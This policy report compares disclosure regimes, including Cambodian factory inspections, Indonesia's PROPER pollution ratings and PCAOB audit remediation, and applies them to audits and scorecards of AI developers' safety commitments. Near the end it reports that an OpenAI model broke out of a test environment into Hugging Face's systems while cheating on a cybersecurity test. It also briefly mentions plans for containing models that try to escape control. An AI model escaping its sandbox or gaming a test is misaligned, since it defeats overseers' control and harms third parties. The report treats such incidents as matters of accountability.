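The 2014 database allowed a better comparison because the programme published only part of what its monitors checked. *Lights On* (Robertson, 2019) uses inspections from 2001 to 2017 to compare compliance on the 21 critical issues, which were published, with compliance on the other requirements before and after the change. Under this method, called difference-in-differences, if compliance on the published issues rises by 3 points while compliance on the rest falls by 1, the estimated effect is 4 points.

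| Comparison for the 21 published issues | Extra improvement after 2014 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All other requirements | 2.6 |
| The other 31 requirements on the longer list | 2.7 |
| Requirements on neither list | 4.5 |

The estimates control for each factory's size, the region its owners came from, whether it had an international buyer registered with the programme, and the year. They are much smaller than those of Ang and colleagues, partly because they measure overall compliance rather than the chance of fixing a fault. Average compliance across all requirements fell from 93.8 per cent in 2010 to 88.6 per cent in 2017.

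A relative gain like this could mean that factories did more for their workers, or that they moved effort from unpublished requirements to published ones. Robertson thinks the larger gap in the last row fits the second explanation. The regressions show no significant change in compliance with the unpublished requirements, but they also adjust for each year separately, so they can't show whether factories neglected those requirements.

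Naming did not help the factories on the low-compliance list, where compliance fell by 3.6 points relative to the rest after 2014. Some of the fall may be a selection effect, since factories are listed because their scores are low. But Robertson found that many of these factories were small, similar in size to the low-compliance factories that had closed. They may have lacked the money to improve. Listed factories with an international buyer did much better than those without one. The journal version of *Lights On* (2020) likewise found that compliance improved on the critical issues, but that the worst factories did not improve relative to the others.

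This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that publishing factories' names improved compliance even among those without a reputation-conscious buyer. Changes in trade rules may partly explain the difference. Stanford Law School and the Worker Rights Consortium suggest that in the quota years, better factories and the Commerce Ministry may have pressured laggards to improve, because poor results threatened the whole industry's access to the American market. By 2014, one factory's poor results did less harm to the others.

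### What monitors could see

If publicity caused the gains, they should have begun at about the time publication resumed, in the first quarter of 2014. Robertson looked for when each group of critical issues changed direction and found that none did so in that quarter. Two groups turned from decline to improvement fairly close to it. Emergency preparedness, which covers evacuation drills and fire exits, turned in the third quarter of 2013, when the programme announced that it would resume naming factories. Correct calculation of bonuses and leave turned in late 2014.

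Publicity did not work on everything that is easy to see. A monitor can check a machine guard as easily as an exit door, which takes seconds, and average compliance on machine guards was about the same as on emergency preparedness, at 84 per cent. Yet compliance on machine guards kept getting worse.

The study can't show whether naming improved the conditions that are hardest to see. Factories scored 98.6 per cent on a group of core rights that includes freedom from child labour, forced labour and sexual harassment, and 97.5 per cent on union rights, so there was almost no room for measurable improvement. Those scores are also doubtful. Workers interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Better Factories Cambodia* (2015) described managers who coached them before inspections and hid children under desks. One factory used a light near the roof to warn staff that visitors had arrived. In 2010, after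 a strike over wages, factories suspended or fired hundreds of union leaders and activists, and Stanford Law School and Worker Rights Consortium found no mention of this in the programme's public reports.

The programme told Human Rights Watch that it knew about the coaching. Its monitors inspect over two consecutive days, record a wait of more than 30 minutes at the gate as a refusal of entry, and talk to some workers outside at lunchtime. Human Rights Watch could not obtain the inspection reports to see whether the monitors had noticed the practices that workers described.

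The programme mainly covers factories with export licences, so factories could also move work outside the monitors' reach. One factory required no overtime, but its managers encouraged staff to work nights and Sundays for subcontractors, and trucks picked up the workers outside the gates. An inspector checking overtime inside that factory would have found little wrong.

### Other changes around 2014

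In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers, which gave buyers everywhere more reason to ask about safety. In 2014 Cambodia's Labour Ministry also set up new inspection teams, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Role of the Government Labor Inspectorate*. Comparing requirements within the same factories removes influences that affect all the requirements equally, but not the influence of buyers or officials who care about particular ones, such as fire exits. Those buyers and officials were likely to care about the 21 issues, which the programme chose in consultation with the government, manufacturers, unions and brands, according to Better Factories Cambodia's *Transparency Factsheet*.

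Publication prompted some of the ministry's work. Ministry officials and the programme jointly inspected the ten factories on the first low-compliance list, and the officials warned some of them. By December 2014 the ministry had fined the factories that failed to act, but the government had not revoked any export licences.

The programme's own figures are more favourable than Robertson's. Better Factories Cambodia (2014) reported that violations of the critical issues at the first 51 factories fell from 59 to 34 between December 2013 and February 2014, just before the first release. Better Work describes one factory that, after thirteen assessments over more than ten years, fixed 38 of its 47 violations in 2013 in anticipation of the publicity. These cases are good evidence that some managers acted early, as some chemical companies did. The totals are weaker evidence because a factory could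 request one extra visit before publication to confirm its improvements, and a factory that had got worse had no reason to request one, so the count could hardly go up.

### Objections from manufacturers and labour groups

When the programme announced in September 2013 that it would name factories again, the manufacturers' association warned that buyers might leave Cambodia, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Labour monitor to name factories*. Ken Loo, the association's secretary-general, gave a reasonable example. After monitors found under-age workers at five factories, one buyer promptly dropped its supplier instead of helping to solve the problem. Jill Tucker, who ran the programme, agreed that working towards a solution would have been better, the Post reported.

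Loo also accused the programme of having "gone beyond its mandate". The association urged factories to turn monitors away unless government officials came with them. Thirteen brands, including Nike and H&M, asked it to withdraw this demand (Open Development Cambodia's *Brands tell GMAC to dial it down*). The association said it supported transparency and objected only to the rush. Tucker replied that consultations had lasted more than a year and that the association had "clearly stated their opposition to transparency".

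Labour groups thought the programme published too little, and for the wrong readers. Its first head refused to discuss factory reports with workers because he feared they would use the reports to justify strikes, and he shared parts only after unions protested. Even after 2014, unions could buy a full report only if the factory agreed. Solidar Suisse's *Using Public Data Project Public Report* (2020) found the database the most useful public source for its work with factory workers, but concluded that it existed mainly to reassure international buyers and that workers would find it hard to use.

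The two sides did agree that the programme should publish which brands bought from each factory, so that the brands would share the blame for what monitors found.

### Publishing only some AI audit findings

A voluntary scheme for AI developers could copy the 2014 design and improve on it. For example, an auditor could check six developers against the same 20 commitments twice a year. For the first year, the scheme would not publish findings on individual companies, which would give a baseline. It would then choose ten commitments at random, tell the developers which ones, and publish each company's findings on only those ten. The random choice matters because Cambodia published findings on the issues that buyers and officials already cared about most, so it is hard to separate the effect of publication from the effect of their attention.

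Suppose that developers keep 70 per cent of both sets of commitments at the start. If a year later they keep 85 per cent of the published ones and 72 per cent of the others, publication seems to have added 13 points. If they instead keep only 60 per cent of the others, the same calculation gives 25 points, although they have improved by only 2.5 points overall. To detect whether developers are shifting effort to the published commitments, the scheme could start publishing at three developers a year before the other three. If the early starters neglect their unpublished commitments, their results on these should fall behind those of the late starters, which have no reason yet to shift effort.

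Pausing publication would be a poor way to test its effect on some commitments. Software that blocks unsigned launches would probably stay in place afterward, as a new fire exit does. Tests that staff must repeat for every model are more likely to lapse, as evacuation drills are. Publication might also make auditors more lenient, as it seems to have done with inspectors in Los Angeles, so a second auditor should recheck a sample of both sets.

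Six developers and 20 commitments give 120 results in each round, but results from the same company tend to change together, since one new head of safety could affect all 20. Only a large effect would therefore be distinguishable from chance. The experiment would also measure only what publication adds to private reporting. Cambodian buyers could pay for full factory reports even in the years when factories were not publicly named, just as OpenAI's business customers can already read its SOC 2 report.

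## Regimes that publish only what is not fixed

Before the Cambodian programme published results in 2014, it let a factory ask for one extra visit to confirm its improvements. Two regulators have gone much further, making it central to how they publish that those they regulate can first fix faults in private. Indonesia's environmental agency did this with polluting plants in 1995, and the US regulator of audit firms does it after every inspection that finds weak quality controls.

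### Indonesia's five colours

Indonesia had pollution standards but could hardly enforce them. *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* (García, Afsah and Sterner, 2008) reports that BAPEDAL, the environmental agency, had never fined a polluter and that the authorities lost 90 per cent of their environmental and health cases in court. From 1989 polluting companies agreed with provincial vice-governors to clean up their discharges into rivers, but the agreements were not binding and the public never saw their details.

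In June 1995 BAPEDAL launched PROPER, the Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation and Rating, which gave each plant a colour for its water pollution:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Gold | International standards of excellence, covering air pollution and hazardous waste as well |
| Green | Discharges no more than half the legal limit, with good maintenance and records |
| Blue | Meets the legal standard |
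| Red | Makes some effort but breaks the standard |
| Black | Makes virtually no effort, or causes serious damage |

The rating was strict. Makarim, Ridho and colleagues (1995) explain in *What Is PROPER?* that a plant could not get a Blue if it exceeded the limit for even one pollutant in one month out of six. They expected campaigners to distrust ratings from a government that wanted rapid industrial growth, so BAPEDAL had to avoid looking lenient.

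BAPEDAL rated 187 plants in the first round, and those it selected had to take part. It named only the five that earned a Green. It published only totals for the other 182: 61 Blue, 115 Red and 6 Black. According to *Regulation in the Information Age* (Afsah, Laplante and Wheeler, 1997), nobody knew how people living near a Black plant would react. BAPEDAL therefore told the Black and Red plants their colours privately and gave them until December to improve before it named them. It then released the new ratings one industry at a time, to stay in the newspapers longer.

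### What the plants did

*Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2004) tracks the 168 plants that BAPEDAL rated in all four rounds between 1995 and 1998.

| Colour | June 1995 (private) | December 1995 | July 1997 | June 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Red | 103 | 95 | 77 | 91 |
| Blue | 55 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Green | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Share meeting the standard | 35% | 42% | 52% | 45% |

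During the six private months, 33 plants moved up and 20 moved down, which the totals don't show. Some of this was probably luck, because the rule was so strict that a single bad month could turn a Blue plant Red, and a good half-year could turn a Red plant Blue. The fall in 1998 came during the Asian financial crisis, when many companies had more urgent problems than waste water.

To estimate PROPER's own effect, García López and colleagues also studied plants outside the programme. These plants had taken part in the earlier river agreements, but BAPEDAL apparently lacked the budget to rate them. The data were monthly readings of two common measures of water pollution from June 1993 to June 1997, covering 132 plants for one measure and 138 for the other. Nearly six in ten of the plants were in PROPER.

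Among plants with poor records before June 1995, PROPER cut the concentration of pollution by about a third on both measures. For the first measure, the logarithmic model estimates a change of −0.178 from one month after a plant joined and a further −0.212 from six months after, which together amount to a cut of 32 per cent. Plants with good records did not react at first, and their later improvement disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

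The timing of the cuts matters more here than the total. Plants in the first round cut their pollution by an estimated 16 per cent, roughly half the eventual reduction, in the months when BAPEDAL knew their colours but had not yet publicly named any poor performers. The other half should not be credited to naming alone, because new treatment equipment can take months to install.

The evidence has weaknesses. Plants supplied more than a third of the readings themselves, and on one of the two measures their figures were 13 to 24 per cent below the agency's. The model corrects for that average gap, but not for under-reporting that began only after a plant joined. BAPEDAL did not choose the plants at random, and Afsah had been on the World Bank team that helped develop PROPER. Plants could also have lowered their concentrations by adding water, but this is a smaller worry because water use at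 the 44 plants with usable data rose by only about 10 per cent. The study is still much better evidence than the World Bank's *Indonesia's Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation, and Rating (PROPER)*, which reports a 40 per cent fall in pollution without comparing the plants with any others.

### Which plants responded, and to what

García and colleagues then looked at 145 plants to find out which kinds had improved their colour. Those that started as Black or Red were 41 percentage points more likely than the others to have improved by July 1997, although luck will have exaggerated this, since a plant that happens to do badly in the first round tends to do better in the next. Foreign ownership made a large difference too. Seven of the eight Red plants with a foreign shareholder had improved by then, compared with 25 of the 72 privately owned by Indonesians. Plants on crowded Java improved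 faster in the first six months, but after two years they were no longer clearly ahead. The number of employees made no difference.

Foreign owners lacked the political connections of local businesses, and campaigners could embarrass them in their home countries as well as in Indonesia. They also had better technology and easier credit, so repairs may have been cheaper for them. The data can't separate these explanations.

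Some owners, foreign or not, were learning about their own plants. The World Bank's case study describes owners who discovered that their managers had misrepresented the plants' compliance. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later book on PROPER, Afsah, Blackman and colleagues recall managers who said the regulator seemed to know more about the plants than they did. In a 1998 survey of managers, reported in Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda (2004), *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?*, better information about a plant's own emissions emerged as a key reason managers cut them.

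According to the survey, a private report would probably not have been enough, because managers also ranked pressure from communities and the news media high among their reasons for acting, and the information seemed to work together with that pressure. One factory owner who wanted to sell shares on the stock market worried that a poor rating would lower their price. Within three months the company had bought pollution equipment and reached Blue, and it then listed its shares.

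However, there was less press coverage than BAPEDAL had hoped. According to the World Bank, newspapers named only 5 per cent of the worst performers. Owners may have been responding more to the consequences they feared from publication than to any that followed.

An AI developer's safety team usually understands its models better than a visiting auditor does, so audits may teach its engineers less than BAPEDAL taught plant managers. Its executives and directors are more like the Indonesian owners. They depend on what their staff tell them, and an outsider's report may be their first sign that a safeguard they promised in public is not working.

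### Twelve months for an audit firm to repair itself

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Its inspection reports cover faults in particular audits and, in a separate Part II, weaknesses in the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its auditors.

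The public does not see Part II when the Board issues a report. The Act bars the Board from ever publishing a criticism in Part II that the firm deals with to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. Because criticisms resolved in time stay private, a firm has a reason to act quickly and to discuss its faults with the inspectors. The Board expects the largest firms, which it inspects every year, to send it a draft repair plan within 60 days.

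PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes how its staff judge a firm's response to a criticism. They ask whether the firm changed anything and whether the change addresses the criticism, is well designed, was in operation by the deadline, and works. If the Board then decides against the firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a private review. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the Board publishes the criticism.

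The Board looks for good faith and "reasonable progress", so it can treat a criticism as "remedied" while the repair is still under way, provided the firm could not have finished sooner. Strong efforts can also count in a firm's favour even if inspectors later find the same kind of fault again. Staff are stricter about recurring criticisms, and more training may not be enough to resolve them.

On 17 October 2011 the PCAOB published its criticisms of the quality controls at Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms. The criticisms came from a May 2008 inspection report, so the public saw them more than three years after Deloitte did. In its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, issued the same day, the PCAOB said that publication meant only that a firm had made too little progress in the 12 months after its report. It said publication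 did not show that the firm's controls were worse than its competitors', and did not take into account any fixes made after those 12 months.

The Deloitte case is therefore a poor guide to how clients respond to published findings. An investor reading the criticisms in 2011 could not tell whether they still applied, or whether another large firm had faced similar ones and satisfied the Board in time. If clients stayed, they may have ignored the findings, or they may have sensibly judged that old criticisms of one of the four firms were little help in choosing among them. Whether clients stayed or left would be better evidence if the findings had been recent and easy to compare across firms.

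The rule is still in force, and the PCAOB's *Remediation* page lists the firms that failed to satisfy it, with the public version of each report. The Board's staff added guidance on repairs in October 2024, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Publishes Extra Guidance on Remediation Process* (2024), and the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of QC 1000* (2024) approved a new standard for firms' quality controls. Neither changed the 12-month deadline, which Congress set.

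### Repair and prevention pull in different directions

Delaying publication gives a company more reason to fix a fault, because fixing it avoids the bad publicity altogether. If the scheme publishes every finding immediately, a fix can undo only part of the harm to the company's reputation. But a company that expects a private warning has less reason to avoid the fault in the first place.

Larkfield, the invented AI developer, can still get its testing done on time by hiring more testers for $10 million. Suppose a published finding costs it $30 million in lost business, fixing the fault promptly after publication wins back $12 million of that, and the next audit has an even chance of catching the fault.

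| | Findings published at once | Findings published only if not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| If caught, and it hires the testers | 10 + 18 = 28 | 10 |
| If caught, and it does nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Expected cost of waiting for the audit | 14 | 5 |
| Cost of hiring the testers now | 10 | 10 |

Once the auditor has caught the fault, Larkfield gains 20 by fixing it under delayed publication, compared with 2 if the finding is already public. If publicity were a little harder to undo, Larkfield would not fix a public fault at all. Before the audit, immediate publication gives the stronger incentive. Larkfield hires the testers now, because waiting costs 14 on average. Under delayed publication it waits, because the worst outcome is paying for the testers later.

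BAPEDAL avoided much of this problem by giving the first group of plants a single grace period and then publishing ratings at intervals. A plant that let its treatment system deteriorate in 1996 could expect to be named in the next ratings. The American rule gives firms a new 12 months to fix faults with each report. A firm with recurring faults faces a stricter test, but its faults are not published immediately.

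Privacy also makes it easier for companies to take part. The number of plants that volunteered for PROPER rose from 11 in June 1995 to 23 by December. These plants were cleaner than average, so the increase is weak evidence on whether a grace period attracts companies with something to hide, the ones a voluntary AI scheme most needs. A grace period still seems likely to attract them, because a company with a known weakness would risk less by letting an auditor in.

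The delay withholds information that the public could use. In the second half of 1995 the public knew that six plants in the first round were rated Black but not which ones, so people living downstream could not tell whether their river was affected, take precautions or press the owner for a repair. Readers also cannot tell why nothing has been published about an audit firm's quality controls. The inspectors may have found no problem, the firm may have fixed one, or the Board may still be deciding.

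### An AI safety finding with a deadline

Whether to delay publishing a finding depends on what it is. Suppose an auditor tells Larkfield that its safety team signed a release form two days late. Publishing that helps no attacker, so the scheme can publish it straight away with Larkfield's response. But if the auditor also finds a way round the filter that stops a Larkfield model from helping with cyberattacks, publishing the method immediately would help the people the filter is meant to stop.

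The scheme could still publish a short notice about the filter that day. It would state that one serious finding was open, identify the models and commitment concerned, and give Larkfield's 30 April deadline for fixing it. Larkfield would have to tell government security officials and affected business customers more, in confidence, so that they could take precautions. BAPEDAL's first announcement was roughly similar, because it gave the number of plants that had failed before the public learned their names.

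Twelve months would be far too long. Larkfield launched four models in the six months its first audit covered, so at that rate it would launch eight more before the public heard about a fault that might affect all of them. Sixty days seems reasonable to fix a filter. Rebuilding a data centre's security might take longer, and the scheme could allow extra time if it published the new deadline and the reason for it.

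On 30 April the scheme would publish the finding whether or not Larkfield had fixed it. This departs from the American rule and restores some of the incentive to prevent faults. If the repair had worked, the entry would include a description of the weakness, how long it had existed and the date of the fix. If the repair had failed, the scheme would disclose that but leave out the steps an attacker would need, and Larkfield's certificate would be at risk. Repeat faults would get no private period unless the details were dangerous.

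Larkfield should not decide whether a fault is fixed, and the auditor it pays should not decide alone, because outsiders could not detect a generous decision made in private. The scheme could appoint a second firm, without Larkfield's involvement, to attack the filter again and publish its verdict. A plan to fix a fault should not count as a repair. RSPO gave IOI its palm oil certificates back before experts had checked the plantations, and the American test also allows for work in progress. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the finding should be published anyway so that the company doesn't gain from delay.

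All this would be harder to enforce under a voluntary scheme than it is for either regulator. BAPEDAL could select a plant whether or not its owner agreed, and the PCAOB inspects every firm that wants to audit companies listed in the United States. Neither needs a company's permission to publish. An AI developer could resign from a voluntary scheme on 29 April, or use a contractual right to redact the finding. The contract would therefore have to let the scheme publish open findings after a member leaves, and limit redaction to details that would help an attacker.

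Both regulators also have powers beyond publication, although BAPEDAL's were weak in the 1990s. *Government warns 42 firms* (Siboro, 2004) reported that, after PROPER resumed in 2002, the government gave 42 companies rated Black six months to improve or face punishment, which could include a freeze on their operations. Critics still wanted more enforcement. Mas Achmad Santosa, an environmental lawyer quoted by Hotland (2007), argued that ratings had to work alongside regulation and incentives. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* notes that PCAOB can fine audit firms and individual auditors, and that it keeps those cases confidential until they are settled or final. An audit firm that ignores a private criticism therefore risks a fine as well as publication of the criticism.

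## Outside scorecards of AI companies' promises

AI developers made their first safety promises to governments without a regulator or auditor to check them. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer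 and climate change. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it did not cover new models that were no better than OpenAI's GPT-4.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out how it would assess and manage the most severe risks from its models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers that have published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not, including the French developer Mistral. Anyone could see who had missed the deadline, but the commitments didn't assign anyone to check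 whether companies kept their other promises.

A year after the first signatures, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who runs the scorecard site AI Lab Watch, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, as they had promised, but their programmes excluded important safety problems such as ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The commitment was worded so vaguely that even these programmes arguably complied.

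### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that quote the commitments. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

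OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft scored between 73 and 80 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments required. If so, their scores reflect self-selection, and the commitments may have changed little about how they behaved.

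The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but only 17 per cent matches its scores for individual companies.) Rewards for reporting flaws averaged 34 per cent. Some high scores meant little, since 14 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

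A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might also withhold details of its security to avoid helping thieves. But for each of the three indicators on model weight security, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have published some too.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also want governments to fit each promise to the kind of company making it, because some signatories that largely did not develop models were asked to guard model weights. They would also require companies to show publicly what they did, for example in a report six months after signing. Such a report could help outsiders tell whether a company had changed anything or had only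 listed what it was already doing.

### Three scorecards and their results

Other non-profits have scored AI companies more recently. A company can refuse a voluntary audit but not a scorecard, and it has no right to redact the scorecard's results. However, the graders see little that the company has not chosen to reveal. A scorecard would give Larkfield, the invented developer, credit for publishing its rule on release forms, but finding the late signature would require an audit.

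SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the safety frameworks themselves. Its researchers Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so companies can't easily dismiss the missing promises as impossible to make. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all scored zero on that criterion.

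Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for every score, which lets readers check for bias. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, covering topics including test results, governance, whistleblowing and harm caused by products. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

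Some of the 37 indicators have little to do with how safely a company works. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that tests its models carefully could lose marks for opposing the ban.

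Guidelight AI Standards, founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, graded five companies in August 2026 on six practices for keeping their own models under control. These include containing a model that misbehaves, monitoring models in use, and letting outsiders review the safeguards. No company scored above a C+, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*. FAR.AI tests models instead of documents for the leaderboard it announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

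| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Guidelight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | D+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | F |
| xAI | 16% | F | D- |

### Why the rankings disagree

Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but well below it in the other two scorecards. Stelling and colleagues count only what a framework commits a company to do. Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also looks at evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

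Meta's one-point lead also depends on SaferAI's decision to weight four groups of criteria equally. Meta scored 23 per cent on identifying risks, 27 on analysing them, 20 on treating them and 15 on governing them, while Google DeepMind scored 22, 21, 27 and 11. If treating risks counted double, Google DeepMind would lead 21.6 to 21.0. That weighting would be easy to defend, because this group covers the safeguards.

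Scorecards that use the same criteria can still rank companies differently. The Future of Life Institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks but, unlike SaferAI, placed Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-). Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, which may explain some of the difference.

News reports on the same scorecard can also contradict each other. Anthropic shared the top overall grade from Guidelight, and La Nación reported it as one of the two best companies. But Anthropic and Meta scored lowest on publishing a plan for containing a model that tries to escape human control. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian news report that focused on those plans, placed both companies last in its opening summary.

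### When criticism produced a missing document

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Journalists and researchers pointed this out, and Google published a short card in mid-April. In July, when TIME reported on SaferAI's new ratings, SaferAI founder Siméon Campos still called the launch without safety information an "egregious failure".

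Those ratings came three months after the card, so they can't have led Google to publish it. The critics had noticed that one document was missing, which gave Google something more definite to act on than a score of 20 per cent would have.

Publishing the card filled one gap, but it doesn't show that Google tested the model any differently, because a company can write up tests it has already run. To change its practice, Google would have to publish a card with every launch, or hold back a model until the tests were finished. The criticism also did not stop a competitor from doing the same thing. Stelling and colleagues write that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

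In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company.

In a more recent case, OpenAI received a better grade for steps it had already taken. One of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then disclosed more about how it isolates misbehaving models. Guidelight gave it 3 out of 5 for containment, the highest mark, because it had repeatedly paused or stopped work, including training, after safety incidents and had described what had to happen before work resumed. Adler linked the improved mark to the Hugging Face incident, according to Assodigitale. The mark therefore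 reflects real conduct, but the break-in prompted the disclosure, and a company that had never had such an incident would have had less to show the graders.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta's scores have risen over several editions of two scorecards, so they offer a better chance of finding an effect.

| Scorecard | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | 14% | 0% |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 22% | 18% |
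| SaferAI, December 2025 | 21% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2024 | F | D- |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | D | D |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | D | D |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | D+ | F |

*Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) named both companies, along with OpenAI, among those whose risk management SaferAI considered inadequate in its first ratings. Both published safety frameworks four months later, in February 2025. Campos told the news site Semafor that companies had not even been writing down their plans at first, and that doing so was "a big step" for many of them (*AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

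The Seoul deadline explains the timing of Meta's framework better than the ratings do. Meta committed in May 2024 to publish a framework, five months before SaferAI first rated the company. It released the document days before the Paris summit and described it as "in line with" the Seoul commitments. The ratings may have influenced what Meta wrote, but nobody has shown that they did.

SaferAI had also changed its method. In 2024 it gave credit for published research and model documentation, but from 2025 it looked only at the frameworks. That change probably helped a company with a new framework and hurt one whose strength was research, which may partly explain why Meta overtook Google DeepMind. Meta's scores of 14 and 22 per cent are therefore not fully comparable.

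In April 2026, Meta announced a stricter framework and a safety report on one model, Muse Spark, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The Future of Life Institute's experts raised Meta's grade that summer, and the institute praised the greater detail on threats. By then California's SB 53, in force since January, required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the institute noted that companies were updating theirs as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta might have published much of this without any scorecard. Guidelight still found few concrete plans for controlling misbehaving models and gave Meta its F.

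xAI's scores rose for the same reason as Meta's and then fell. Its February framework promised that outsiders would test its safeguards and included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds and no promise of outside testing, and in many places "would" had become "may". In 2026 xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, and its grade fell to an F. A company can't leave a scorecard, but it can stop cooperating with the graders.

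### Promises that companies weakened while being graded

The most serious evidence against scorecards is that the leading companies retreated from important promises while several groups were grading them. The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to specified dangers. Axios reported this under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still took the top three places. Anthropic kept its C+, and OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, which is a small penalty even if the retreat was the only reason for it.

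Stelling and colleagues' scores did reflect some of the changes. For example, SaferAI marked down Google DeepMind's third framework for allowing the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk to what competitors' models already posed. If several companies reason this way, each can lower its standards because the others have, and a ranking that compares them with one another may barely change.

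Some retreats from safety commitments are more defensible than others. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors carried on, and published a long explanation. By contrast, in May 2025 it removed a commitment on insider threats days before releasing the Claude 4 models that the commitment would have covered. TIME reported that the removal was part of the reason Anthropic's SaferAI score fell. Scorecards are useful because graders who compare successive versions of a framework can catch changes that a company has not explained.

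Scorecards may also work more by helping campaigners than by directly influencing the companies they grade. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index that rates technology companies on users' rights. Kogen read the organisers' internal documents, interviewed people at companies and campaign groups, and concluded that the index had given social movements clear and newsworthy information to use. This shows how a score can lead to pressure on companies, but not that such pressure has made any AI company safer.

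### What a low score measures

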